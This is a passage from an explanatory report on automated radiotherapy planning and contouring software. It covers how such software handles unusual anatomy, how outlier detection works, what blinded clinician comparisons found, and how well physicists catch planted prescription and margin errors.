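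Optimisers also work only towards the aims they are given, and the standard aims for prostate cancer don't cover metal hips. Metal weakens the beam and makes the dose behind it hard to calculate, so planners try not to send beams through it. *Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy (SBRT) in prostate cancer* (2024) describes one method, which is to draw a structure extending 1 cm around the implant and limit the structure's dose to 5 Gy. Without such a structure or a restriction on the beam angles, nothing stops the optimiser from sending beams through the hip.

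*The Role of Proton Therapy for Prostate Cancer* (2024) reports on conventional and proton plans for ten patients with a simulated hip implant. In the conventional plans, reducing the dose to the implant markedly reduced target coverage. A reviewer who sees unusually low coverage in a patient with a metal hip may therefore be looking at a reasonable compromise.

### Conditions that don't show in the contours

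Templates can fail for patients whose anatomy looks normal, such as Harms's patient with scarred lungs in the debate by Cardenas and colleagues. Suppose a template limits the average lung dose to 20 Gy and the plan gives 17 Gy. In many optimisers, the penalty for an aim falls to zero once the plan meets it, so the software does not search for a lower lung dose, even if a 12 Gy plan would treat the tumour almost as well.

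The automatic check Cardenas proposes would catch a missed aim, but this plan meets every aim, and the patient's lungs may have an ordinary size and shape. So someone has to read the medical notes and change the aims before the software runs. In BRIGHT, a team can tighten an aim or add a new one for a single patient, and Dickhoff and colleagues write that this doesn't lengthen the run.

### Tests on deliberately difficult patients

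The largest tests on difficult anatomy concern software that draws contours. They matter for planning because any planner that uses those contours inherits their errors. Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, tested a product on 69 patients with treatment sites in the chest or male pelvis. They classed 39 as atypical:

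- Ten had a collapsed lung and five had a pacemaker.
- Ten had a gel spacer between the prostate and rectum.
- Nine had a lot of gas in the rectum.
- Five had an artificial hip.

Two oncologists and two physicists scored every contour. The researchers counted a contour as a failure if at least two of the four said that it needed complete redrawing or that the software hadn't recognised the organ.

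| Organ | Failures in typical patients | Failures in atypical patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 10% | 60% |
| Oesophagus | 16% | 40% |
| Seminal vesicles | 0% | 38% |
| Heart | 0% | 27% |
| Rectum | 0% | 17% |
| Bladder | 0% | 13% |
| Prostate | 0% | 0% |
| Spinal canal | 0% | 0% |

Much of this didn't show in the average scores. The average overlap in the chest fell only from 0.86 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match between the software's contour and the expert's. The researchers attributed 35 of the 49 failed contours to anatomy and 10 to image artefacts, and they couldn't explain the other four.

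Tozuka and colleagues also took the dose each of the 34 pelvic patients had received and measured it on both the software's and the expert contours. Five bladders and seven rectums appeared to break a dose limit on the software's contours but met it on the expert ones. The reviewers had failed the software's contour in only one of those five bladder cases, so a contour can look usable and still change whether a plan appears to meet its dose limits.

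The reverse happened once, when the software's contour understated the dose to a rectum by 4.25 Gy and wrongly made it appear to meet its limit for the highest doses. This kind of error is rarer but more dangerous, because the list of aims shows no failure that would prompt anyone to look again.

Kanwar, Merz and colleagues (2023), in *Stress-testing pelvic autosegmentation algorithms using anatomical edge cases*, searched the records of 950 consecutive prostate cancer patients and found 112 (11.8%) with at least one unusual feature, such as a very large prostate, a metal hip or a urinary catheter. They ran three commercial contouring tools on these patients and on 19 ordinary ones. The deep-learning tool was the most robust, but it did significantly worse in patients with two or more unusual features and especially badly in those with metal hips. In patients with a catheter, the typical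 overlap for the bladder fell from 0.95 to 0.72.

The type of abnormality didn't reliably predict the result. The software handled most enlarged prostates reasonably well and a few very badly, and one of the worst results came from a patient in the ordinary group whose scan was short. The tools are now several years old, and Kanwar and colleagues didn't calculate the effect on dose. They published the scans, and Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used them for half of the 20 cases in their test of human reviewers, *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*.

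In a patient with severe curvature of the spine, a commercial tool contoured the kidneys and liver in the wrong place, according to *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* (2025).

### How software can flag an unfamiliar patient

Knowledge-based planning systems already include statistics for finding outliers in their training data. *The effect of integrating knowledge‐based planning with multicriteria optimization in treatment planning* describes two of them. Cook's distance measures how much the fitted model would change if the developers left one plan out. The modified Z-score measures how far one value lies from the middle of the group:

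M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

Here x is the patient's value and MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the group's values from their median. The factor 0.6745 puts the result on roughly the same scale as an ordinary Z-score, which counts standard deviations from the average. The planning system flags a plan if M is above 3.5.

In an invented example, eight patients have bladder volumes of 150, 170, 180, 200, 210, 230, 260 and 600 ml. The median is 205 ml and the MAD is 30 ml. For the largest bladder, the modified Z-score is M = 0.6745 × 395 / 30 = 8.9, far above the threshold. Its ordinary Z-score is only 2.4, below the usual cut-off of 3, because the 600 ml value raises both the average and the standard deviation. In a group of eight, no patient's ordinary Z-score can reach 3.

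Senkesen and colleagues used both statistics, along with a measure of how badly the model predicted each plan. They reviewed each flagged plan instead of automatically excluding it, and re-optimised it where that seemed appropriate, since a plan can stand out because the patient is unusual or because the planner did a poor job. *Implementation, Dosimetric Assessment, and Treatment Validation of Knowledge-Based Planning (KBP) Models* (2023) calls the first a geometric outlier and the second a negative dosimetric outlier, which the manufacturer recommends replanning.

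A clinic could apply the same arithmetic to each new patient, but scoring one measurement at a time misses unusual combinations. Suppose a patient's left lung is two standard deviations larger than average and the right lung two standard deviations smaller, as might happen when one lung has collapsed. Neither value is extreme on its own, but the Mahalanobis distance takes into account that the two lungs usually vary together. If their correlation is 0.8, this patient's distance is 6.3, compared with 2.1 if both lungs were two standard deviations larger than average.

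*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) examines this measure for medical images. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland et al., 2024) instead considers the distance to the nearest training examples.

Neural networks can also produce a map of their own uncertainty. *Towards Integrating Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation into the Radiotherapy Workflow* (2024) trains eight networks, each on a different part of the data. Each one contours the same scan four times with random parts of the network switched off, which gives 32 predictions. The map shows how much they vary at each point. *Toward Actionable Digital Twins for Radiation-Based Imaging and Therapy* (2026) applies a similar method to predicted doses and draws a 95% band around each organ's dose-volume curve. A narrow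 band means the predictions agree, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

The measured results vary widely. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (2026), the average uncertainty of a scan separated familiar from unfamiliar prostate MRI scans perfectly. In *Can input reconstruction be used to directly estimate uncertainty* (2023), a study of predicting proton doses for head and neck cancer, a similar method would have wrongly flagged two patients as outliers. When the network also redrew the patient's CT scan, a badly redrawn scan was a better sign that the dose prediction would be wrong.

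Software can also compare the prescription with those of similar past patients. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* (Thropp, Hepel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on records from Brown University Health in Rhode Island. For brain treatments, the algorithm had an F1 score of 99% for one technique and 90% for another. The F1 score combines the share of atypical prescriptions caught with the share of warnings that were right. The researchers made up the atypical prescriptions, so real ones may be harder to detect.

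Even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose one catches 90% of patients with unusual anatomy and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If unusual anatomy is as common as Kanwar and colleagues found, the detector would correctly flag 106 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 88. A flag may also come from a different scanner or a departure from the scanning protocol rather than the patient's anatomy, according to *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026).

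### When extra doubt is justified

Extra doubt is justified when the unusual feature affects something the software relied on. With a collapsed lung or a metal hip, the reviewer should look at the contours first. With a predictive planner, the vendor or the department's physicist should be able to say whether the training data included similar patients. If the patient has scarred lungs or has had radiation before, someone should check whether the standard aims are still suitable. Replanning by hand doesn't solve these problems by itself, because the new plan may use the same wrong contour or unsuitable aims.

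Reviewers' doubts can lead them to reject sound plans when they compare those plans with what an ordinary patient would get. *Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review* (2026) distinguishes plans that contain errors from plans that follow the guidelines with unconventional settings. For the woman with the off-centre tumour, the conventional pear-shaped dose distribution would have put a very high dose where there was no target.

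Comparing the plan with others for the same patient is more useful. If the reviewer objects to low target coverage, the software can search again with a looser organ limit and show how much more dose the organ would receive. If no plan does better, the anatomy or the implant is probably limiting the plan. Rejecting it anyway would make the brachytherapy patient wait longer for another plan that will probably miss the same aims.

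## Blinded comparisons and decisions about real patients

A reviewer who knows that software made a plan may judge the software rather than the plan, so researchers often hide where each plan came from. They obtain an automated plan and a manual plan for the same patient, based on the same scan, contours and prescription, and remove anything that identifies the planner. Doctors then say whether each plan is good enough and which one they would use.

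Most of these comparisons involve past patients, so the doctors' choices don't affect treatment. Researchers in Toronto also ran one in which the chosen plan was used to treat the patient, and doctors picked the software's plan much less often than they had for past patients.

### What "acceptable" and "preferred" measure

"Clinically acceptable" has no agreed definition, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023), a review by Baroudi, Brock and colleagues at MD Anderson Cancer Center. Usually at least three oncologists rate each plan on a scale of three to five points, from acceptable through minor and major revisions to unacceptable. The criteria for the top rating differ between studies.

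In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, Nemoto, Saito and colleagues (2025) counted a plan as acceptable if it met every dose limit in the trial protocols their hospital followed. Two oncologists judged all 16 automated plans acceptable. They then said which plan they preferred, considering factors the protocols leave out, such as the overall shape of the dose. For the eight patients with tumours away from the centre of the chest, one oncologist preferred the automated plan in five cases and the other in three.

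A doctor can prefer the better of two poor plans, so a preference doesn't show that either plan is good. The reported preference rate also depends on how researchers count ties. In *Clinical acceptability of automated radiation treatment planning*, the study by Olanrewaju and colleagues that Cardenas cites, 47% of reviews favoured the automated plan, 27% favoured the clinical one and 25% found them equivalent. The paper adds the ties to the automated plan's share and reports that 72% of reviewers preferred the automated plan or found the two equivalent. If reviewers had been forced to choose and had split the ties evenly, about 60% would have favoured the automated plan.

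The display can also affect how reviewers judge a plan. Oncologists often read a plan from isodose lines, which join points that receive the same dose. Baroudi and colleagues warn that a poor choice of lines or colours can mislead a reviewer, so a fair test uses the same display settings for every plan.

### How much reviewers disagree

In a study by Gronberg and colleagues, which Baroudi and colleagues describe, three physicians each chose one plan from each of the same 20 pairs of head and neck plans. All three picked the same plan for half of the pairs, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

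Physicians can also disagree with their own earlier choices. Ventura and colleagues, also cited in the MD Anderson review, found that for cancers of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat, this disagreement was greater than the disagreement between physicians. Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021), in *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, studied the problem among oncologists and physicists in one Italian department, so different customs at different hospitals don't fully explain it.

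In a study from Eindhoven, *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, Kneepkens, Bakx and colleagues (2022) made three plans for each of 20 past breast cancer patients. One was made by hand, one with the hospital's own deep-learning model and one with a model from RaySearch, a company that sells planning software. Four breast cancer specialists ranked the plans without knowing how each was made. All four accepted 95% of the plans from the hospital's model, 90% of those from RaySearch's model and 90% of the manual ones.

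Their preferences varied much more. One oncologist always preferred the manual plan, and another preferred an automated plan for only one patient. The other two preferred automated plans fairly often. For about half of the patients, the four disagreed on whether the automated plan was worse than the manual one.

The comments suggest why preferences differed. The two who liked the automated plans praised how well the 100% isodose line, which encloses everything receiving at least the full prescribed dose, covered the target. The oncologist who never chose an automated plan was content with coverage by the 95% line. The automated plans gave the target 0.3 to 0.4 Gy more on average, out of 40.05 Gy, which would tend to widen the area inside the 100% line. The extra dose was probably a drawback to someone satisfied with 95%.

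The hospital had also introduced a stricter aim for the average target dose after the models were trained. The planners worked to the old aims for the study, but Kneepkens and colleagues think the planners' recent experience with the stricter aim may have influenced them. Part of the preference for manual plans may therefore reflect this change in practice.

If the two sceptics had been the only reviewers, the automated plans would have lost almost every comparison. Adding more reviewers might have corrected that, but adding twenty more patients would not have.

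### The Toronto prostate study

*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) tested a planner for prostate cancer at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre, first on past patients and then on patients about to start treatment. The planner used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. It learned from the plans of 99 earlier patients at the hospital, all of which had passed peer review. For a new patient, it compared thousands of features of the scan and contours with those of the 99, found the most similar patients and inferred a treatment from theirs.

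After a feasibility test with three reviewers and 17 patients, the main study had two phases. In the simulation phase, oncologists compared an automated and a manual plan for each of 50 men who had already been treated. In the deployment phase, they did the same for 50 men awaiting treatment, and the hospital delivered the plan they chose. A specialised radiation therapist made each manual plan in the usual way. In both phases, the oncologists didn't know which plan was which, and they used the same criteria, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

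The last two rows of the table come from a talk by Alejandro Berlin, an oncologist on the team, as summarised in UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022).

| | Simulation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Oncologists | 7 | 9 |
| Automated plans judged acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Automated plan chosen over the manual one | 83% | 61% |
| Automated plan superior | about 80% | about 80% |
| Automated plan chosen when it was superior | 92% | 71% |

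Over both phases, oncologists judged 89% of the automated plans acceptable and chose 72% of them. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47. Berlin estimated that the planning itself took about 60 minutes by hand and 10 with the software, so most of the hours saved were probably waiting time between steps.

Clinicians still chose the automated plan most of the time when the choice determined a patient's treatment. But with 50 patients, a result of 61% is compatible with a true figure from about 47% to 75%, a range that includes 50%, which would mean no preference.

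### Why the share fell

McIntosh and colleagues concluded that a change in the physicians' perception and preference was the primary cause of the drop (quoted in Ridley, 2021, *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*). Their senior author, the physicist Tom Purdie, told Borfitz (2021, *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*) that physicians went back to the kind of plan they had used before when the two plans were of comparable quality.

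Berlin's figures only partly fit this. If the automated plan was superior for about 80% of patients in both phases, then those patients account for roughly 17 of the 22 points by which the share fell. Doctors were therefore passing over plans that the team considered better, not just breaking ties in favour of the familiar. The two accounts are compatible if many of the "superior" plans were only slightly better.

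The blinding makes it unlikely that distrust of AI caused the drop. The oncologists couldn't see which plan came from the software and, according to UroToday, tended to think that a person had made the better one. A doctor trying to avoid the software would often have rejected the human-made plan by mistake. Caution could still explain the drop, because doctors can prefer a familiar-looking dose without knowing who made the plan.

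Chance alone is a weak explanation for the drop. Hospital Healthcare reports p = 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would occur about one time in fifty if nothing had changed. But the size of the drop is very uncertain. It is somewhere between 5 and 39 points if the 100 decisions are treated as independent, and they weren't fully independent because a handful of oncologists made them all.

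That small group also changed, from seven oncologists to nine. Suppose all seven took part again, the nine shared the patients equally, and the two newcomers never chose an automated plan, like the strictest reviewer in Eindhoven. The overall share would fall from 83% to about 65% without anyone changing their mind. There is no evidence that this happened, but a comparison between two groups of reviewers can't rule it out.

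The patients were also different, though the two groups were similar in age, disease and other characteristics, according to UHN (2021), the hospital network that runs Princess Margaret. They could still have differed in anatomy, but if the deployment patients had been harder for the software, it should have produced the superior plan less often, and Berlin says it did not. This also counts against the idea that the therapists made better manual plans once they knew a patient's treatment was at stake.

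Or the doctors may have read the plans more carefully. They didn't start finding the automated plans unfit, since the share they judged acceptable fell by only six points, which could easily be chance. But a careful reader can accept both plans and still prefer one, perhaps from having met the patient. Berlin's slides called the lower preference for automated plans human "(mis) judgment". That holds only if the team's measure of superiority covered everything the doctors cared about. BRIGHT's developers had to collect unwritten aims from clinicians, which suggests that such measures often leave some out.

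The choices shifted between the phases, and the blinding rules out the simplest kind of prejudice as the reason. The study can't isolate the effect of the stakes, because the patients, the reviewers and the date also changed. According to Hospital Healthcare, McIntosh and colleagues could not fully account for the difference. A cleaner test would show each oncologist the same pairs of plans again, as an exercise, some months after the treatments. The patients and reviewers would then be identical, and researchers would only need to allow for people's ordinary inconsistency, which they can measure by showing some simulated pairs twice. The Toronto simulation included retesting.

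### When real stakes didn't put doctors off

High stakes do not always make doctors return to manual plans. In a prospective, blinded head and neck series that Cardenas cites, three senior oncologists chose the automated plan for 29 of 30 patients, and the hospital treated each patient with the plan they chose.

The results may differ from Toronto's because the automated plans had a larger advantage over the manual ones. In the head and neck, a planner working by hand rarely has time to spare every organ near the target. In this series, the automated plans gave the target a more even dose and the organs significantly less. A prostate plan has fewer conflicts, so a skilled therapist leaves less room for improvement, and a doctor choosing between two good plans loses little by taking the familiar one. Having three oncologists make each comparison may also have reduced the influence of any one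 doctor's habits.

*Toward fully automated multicriterial plan generation* (2013) describes an earlier study in which the physicians treating 20 head and neck patients could also choose between an automated plan and a manual one. The Toronto study added a rehearsal to compare the real decisions with.

### A pipeline that beat plans already delivered

The most lopsided recent result comes from *Learning the Dose Manifold* (Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues, 2026), which tested a complete planning pipeline for head and neck cancer. The pipeline is built around a diffusion model that predicts dose, and it produces a deliverable plan in about 15 minutes.

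For the blinded test, researchers drew 30 past patients at random and showed reviewers only one plan for each. For 15 patients it was the automated plan, and for the other 15 it was the plan used to treat them. Showing plans singly prevented reviewers from working out the source by comparing two versions. It also resembles ordinary approval, where a doctor sees one plan and decides whether it is acceptable. Four reviewers from three countries (three oncologists and a physicist) each rated 20 of the 30 plans.

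Every reviewer who saw them passed 14 of the 15 automated plans without changes. Only one of the 15 delivered plans did as well, and at least one reviewer wanted four of them replanned. The other blinded studies found a much smaller gap:

| Blinded study | Automated plans acceptable | Manual plans acceptable | What counted as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinical acceptability of automated radiation treatment planning* | 88% | 78% | Share of individual reviews |
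| *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* | 94% | 86% | Share of individual reviews |
| Kneepkens and colleagues | 90–95% | 90% | All four reviewers agreed |
| Boyer-Chammard and colleagues | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 | All assigned reviewers agreed |

Requiring unanimity explains some of the low score. If three reviewers each independently passed 70% of plans, all three would pass only 34% of them. But the breast study also required unanimity, and its reviewers still passed 90% of the manual plans.

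A likelier reason is that the delivered plans came from five centres in three countries, each with its own protocols, while the automated plans all came from one system with one style. Reviewers may mark a plan down because it follows another hospital's customs. Consistent with this, among the plans rated by at least two people, reviewers agreed on the rating for 13 of 14 automated plans but only 2 of 14 delivered ones. Doctors had approved all the delivered plans, as they had the Leiden plans that later reviewers accepted in only 30 of 40 judgements.

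The automated plans also lowered the average dose to the right parotid, a salivary gland, by about 4 Gy across all 30 patients, and the dose to the spinal cord by nearly as much. The target dose was 0.6 Gy lower on the usual measure, but every plan still met the coverage limit. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues had recalculated the delivered plans with their own dose software, so the reviewers may have seen slightly different doses from those the original doctors approved.

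The French company Therapanacea funded the work, employs several of the researchers and took part in the design and analysis. More important for a clinic, no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. In this respect the test resembled Toronto's simulation phase, but it had no second phase to show whether the enthusiasm would last.

### Three years of use at Stanford

Stanford evaluated its head and neck planning script in a blinded comparison and then in clinical use, although the second evaluation didn't measure clinicians' choices between plans. Before launching the script in April 2020, the department tested it on ten past patients. Five oncologists reviewed the plans blind, and most of them preferred the automated plan for seven patients and the manual plan for two. They were evenly balanced on the other. The department later compared 1,000 consecutive patients, 500 with manual plans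 from before the launch and 500 with automated plans from after it.

| Average reduction with the script | Ten test patients | 500 patients in routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem, highest dose | 5.1 Gy | 3.6 Gy |
| Spinal cord, highest dose | 2.9 Gy | 2.1 Gy |
| Parotid on the tumour's side, average dose | 4.8 Gy | 3.9 Gy |
| Oesophagus, average dose | 3.9 Gy | No significant difference |

Most of the benefit remained in ordinary practice, but it was less than the small test had shown, so a clinic that promised its staff that full benefit would have disappointed them.

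*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* compares two periods and cautions against treating the results as a head-to-head test. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were women. Dosimetrists may also have made minor adjustments to the automated plans before treatment, so the results reflect the script and its users together. That combined result may be more useful to a clinic deciding whether to adopt such a tool than the script's performance alone.

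Stanford's script sets up the beams and objectives, then pauses for the planner to check them before it starts optimising. Users valued the pause, particularly for patients with unusual anatomy. It also lets them step in where the script is known to be weak, such as when a patient has had radiation before.

### What a clinic can copy

The Toronto team built its software in about six months, but validating it and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. By mid-2021, the hospital was using the software's plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. In his 2022 talk, Berlin reported that an automated plan was selected for about 80% of more than 100 further patients.

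That is close to the 83% in the original simulation. It would be consistent with doctors coming to trust a planner by using it, but the team was also refining the software throughout, and oncologists may have chosen differently once automated plans became the department's standard. It is unclear from UroToday's summary whether these later choices were still blind.

Berlin thinks that other hospitals needn't repeat the early technical work on a planner, but should run their own feasibility study and simulation before using it on patients. One way to do this is silent running, in which the software makes a plan for each new patient in the background while staff plan and treat as usual, and someone then compares the two plans. No patient is exposed to the software's mistakes, and staff learn how well the planner handles the clinic's contouring habits and the kinds of patients left out of published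 studies. Silent running can't show what doctors will do when the choice is real, so it makes sense to follow it with a period in which they see both plans and treat with the one they pick.

This second stage takes a lot of work, because somebody has to keep making manual plans that may go unused. It also can't continue indefinitely. Once Stanford stopped making manual plans, it could compare new patients only with earlier ones. A clinic could keep checking by planning, say, one patient in ten both manually and semi-automatically.

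How the plans are presented to doctors also matters. In Toronto, they appeared in the planning system the oncologists already used, with the usual measures. "We didn't manufacture a new metric for physicians to evaluate," Purdie told Borfitz. According to UHN, the hospital also consulted its oncologists continuously and told them how well the automated plans were performing. Results broken down by reviewer would be especially useful, since they would show whether one doctor's rejections reflect a fault in the software or a preference that colleagues don't share.

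A department can monitor acceptance with a simple rule. Suppose doctors normally accept the automated plan for 80% of patients, and the department investigates whenever they accept 12 or fewer out of 20. If nothing has changed, each batch of 20 has about a 3% chance of triggering an investigation. If acceptance has fallen to 60%, the chance is 58%. A fall might mean that the software has got worse, perhaps after an update or a change of scanner, or that the department has changed its aims. A rise to nearly 100% is also worth investigating, because doctors may have stopped reading the plans closely.

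McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch for related technology, and the Toronto software ran in RaySearch's planning system. Their department had spent nearly a decade on the research. A hospital that buys a finished product starts without that experience, so its staff may need the silent period more than Toronto's did.

### What a preference can't show

None of these studies shows that patients did better. Doctors choose the plan they expect to be good for the patient, and they may be wrong. In the breast study, the automated plans changed the average heart dose by only about 0.01 to 0.02 Gy at the median, yet one oncologist rejected them every time. The patients would have been very unlikely to notice the difference.

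Acceptable plans can also be worse than they need to be. Baroudi and colleagues describe a study in which Moore and colleagues took the plans used to treat patients in an American prostate cancer trial and predicted what a knowledge-based planner could have achieved for the same patients. Moore's group estimated that about 43% of the patients had an avoidable extra risk of more than 5% of developing moderate or worse late damage to the rectum.

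Estimates like this rely on models that convert dose into a probability of side effects or tumour control. These models bring a comparison closer to what matters to the patient, but most use dose-volume figures from a single scan, so they miss the same things as the planning aims, and many leave out the patient's other illnesses. A plan that scores well could still be wrong for a particular patient.

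Lower doses don't always benefit patients either. At Stanford, the highest dose to the brainstem fell from 29.8 to 26.2 Gy on average, but hardly any brainstem tissue had reached 55 Gy in either group, so the reduction may have prevented very little harm. The parotid result is more promising, because damage to these glands causes a dry mouth. The department did not collect data on side effects, so it can't say whether fewer patients had a dry mouth.

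Finding out whether automated planning changes patients' outcomes would require randomly assigning them to automated or manual planning and following them up. If, for example, 40% of patients had a lasting dry mouth after manual planning and 30% after automated planning, a trial would need about 350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tumour control would take longer to measure, and by then the clinic would probably be using newer planning software.

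## What reviewers catch and miss in automated plans

In the blinded comparisons, doctors chose between plans that were mostly sound. In daily practice, reviewers also have to notice when a plan is wrong, and automation changes which mistakes they need to look for. Software copies a prescription into a plan without errors, but if someone types in the wrong dose, it produces an otherwise good plan that delivers that dose.

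### What plan review covers

*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out the minimum checks that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) expects. The planner checks their own work, a physicist reviews the plan, and a technologist checks it again before the first session. During treatment, someone reviews the patient's records at least once every five sessions.

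The physicist mainly checks that the plan belongs to the right patient and scan, treats the correct side of the body, matches the prescription and reaches the treatment machine intact. The radiation oncologist approves every contour and is responsible for the quality of the accepted plan. A physicist who regards contours as the oncologist's job can therefore miss a faulty one.

An AAPM task group proposed 151 items for the first check of an external beam plan, according to *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT*. A physicist who spent ten seconds on each item would need about 25 minutes per patient.

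Physicists miss about a third of errors in review, according to two studies cited in *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022). Gopan and colleagues found that physicists caught 67% of 113 errors. Ford and colleagues found that the physicist's review caught 63%, and that all the checks together, including those by doctors and technologists, caught 97%.

The higher figure depends on reviewers missing different errors. If four checks each caught 63% of errors independently, only about 2% would get through, but if they all missed the same errors, four checks would be no better than one.

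### How a failure mode analysis ranks risks

A team can't guard equally against every possible mistake, so it can use a failure mode and effects analysis to set priorities. The team lists the steps of a process, the ways each step could go wrong and the causes. It then scores each cause from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how much harm it could do and how likely it is to go unnoticed. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number.

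In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) applied this method to the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston develops for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. A user uploads a scan and fills in a request form with the prescription, and the software makes the plan. For a simple four-beam treatment of cervical cancer, the team found 68 possible failures, with 113 causes.

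In one failure, the doctor wants an unusual dose but nobody changes the form's default value. The team scored this 4 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 7 for going unnoticed, which gives a risk priority number of 4 × 9 × 7 = 252. The table compares it with three other failures, using the scores with the tool's own safety checks running.

| What goes wrong | Occurrence | Severity | Chance of going unnoticed | Risk priority number |
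|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software aims the beams at the wrong point because the scan shows extra markers | 7 | 9 | 5 | 315 |
| Doctor doesn't review the plan thoroughly | 3 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| Nobody changes the default prescription when the doctor wanted another | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |
| Someone changes the default prescription to a wrong value | 3 | 9 | 6 | 162 |

Wrongly leaving the default in place scores higher than typing a wrong value, partly because a reviewer who sees the usual dose for that kind of patient has no reason to question it.

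The beam-aiming failure scored 504 before the team added a second, independent algorithm to find the same point. Across all 113 causes, the tool's checks lowered the average score from 91 to 68. But the team estimated these improvements instead of measuring them. It assumed, for example, that a "very effective" check would catch four-fifths of the errors that had previously gone undetected. The occurrence scores for some software faults are more reliable, because the team had run the tool on about 500 past scans.

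The checks did nothing for two of the highest risks, a careless review by the doctor and the unchanged default. Both are human errors.

### Planted errors in 20 prostate plans

In September 2026, Court and colleagues reported an experiment on whether physicists would notice two kinds of user error. They used a newer prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant that contours and plans prostate treatments without human help. They made 20 plans and entered wrong information for five of them.

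Some plans had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60. Others had the wrong safety margin, the extra rim around the target in external beam plans that allows for movement and imprecise positioning. The department's instructions specified 4 mm at the back of the prostate, towards the rectum, and 6 mm in other directions, but these plans had 3 mm all round.

A wrong margin is hard to spot because the software optimises the dose for the volume it is given, so the faulty plans still met their dose aims for the target. Court and colleagues then measured the dose in the volume with the correct margin. The dose received by at least 98% of the prostate volume fell from a median of 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the aim of 57 Gy. For the lymph nodes, it fell from 44.9 Gy to 41.8 Gy, below the aim of 44.65 Gy.

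Five physicists at MD Anderson, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed the plans in the planning system as they normally would. They had the department's instructions but not the request forms, because the researchers assumed many reviewers would never open them. Nobody told the physicists which errors to look for.

In one experiment, reviewers caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. The paper's table lists two plans with a wrong prescription but its results section counts three, so the 80% is based on either ten or fifteen chances to catch an error. The planted errors were also easier to notice because they departed from the usual dose. The experiment didn't include a plan that was wrong because the default dose had been left unchanged.

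Results for the margins were much worse. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four wrong ones. The other three caught all four but also flagged many correct plans.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught (of 4) | Correct margins passed (of 16) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three who checked margins | 4 | 10 | 63% |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 31% |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 13% |
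| Each of the two who didn't check | 0 | 16 | 100% |

Specificity, the share of correct cases that a reviewer passes, means little without sensitivity, the share of wrong cases that the reviewer catches. The two physicists who never looked at margins have perfect specificity, and someone who flagged every plan without opening it would have perfect sensitivity. The third physicist in the table flagged 14 of 16 correct plans, which is only slightly better than flagging them all.

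A fifth of the plans in the experiment had a wrong margin, far more than a clinic should see. If the rate in a clinic were one in 100, even the best of the three physicists would flag about 370 correct margins in 1,000 plans, along with all 10 wrong ones. Colleagues would probably stop acting on the warnings long before they reached a real error.

The physicists also reported poor contours, missed dose limits and a dose calculation that nobody had corrected for a metal hip. Their years of experience made no difference to whether they noticed the margins.

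### Why the extra cues didn't help

Court and colleagues tried two ways of making wrong margins easier to see. One was to include "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the name of each treated volume for the second ten patients. The physicists paid little attention to these names, possibly because they didn't expect to find that information there. Court and colleagues didn't point the names out because that would have revealed what the experiment was about.

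Two of the three physicists who checked margins flagged fewer correct plans in the second half. One went from passing one of eight correct plans to passing four, another went from four to six, and the third stayed at one. The two halves had different patients, and the physicists had more practice by the second, so these small changes don't show that the names helped.

The researchers then returned to the first ten patients and added a reference outline 5 mm outside the target. Specificity still didn't improve. Two of the physicists had been measuring margins with an on-screen ruler, which is difficult because a margin is three-dimensional and some of the structures are small. The third had rebuilt the margins in the planning system, but the plans came from another system. Different software draws the same margin slightly differently, so a small mismatch could look like an error.

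The reference outline may also have been a poor guide. At 5 mm, it matched neither the correct prostate margin (4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere) nor the faulty one (3 mm). A physicist still had to judge differences of one or two millimetres by eye, barely more than the disagreement of up to 1 mm that Court and colleagues consider reasonable between planning systems.

Learning that margins were an issue led one physicist who had ignored them to start flagging them in this last round, but the physicist's checks were still inaccurate.

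All five physicists came from the hospital that develops the software. The experiment did not include the doctors and technologists who would also see a plan in practice, and one of them might have caught a wrong margin, particularly the oncologist who had asked for a different margin.

### Contours that nobody checked

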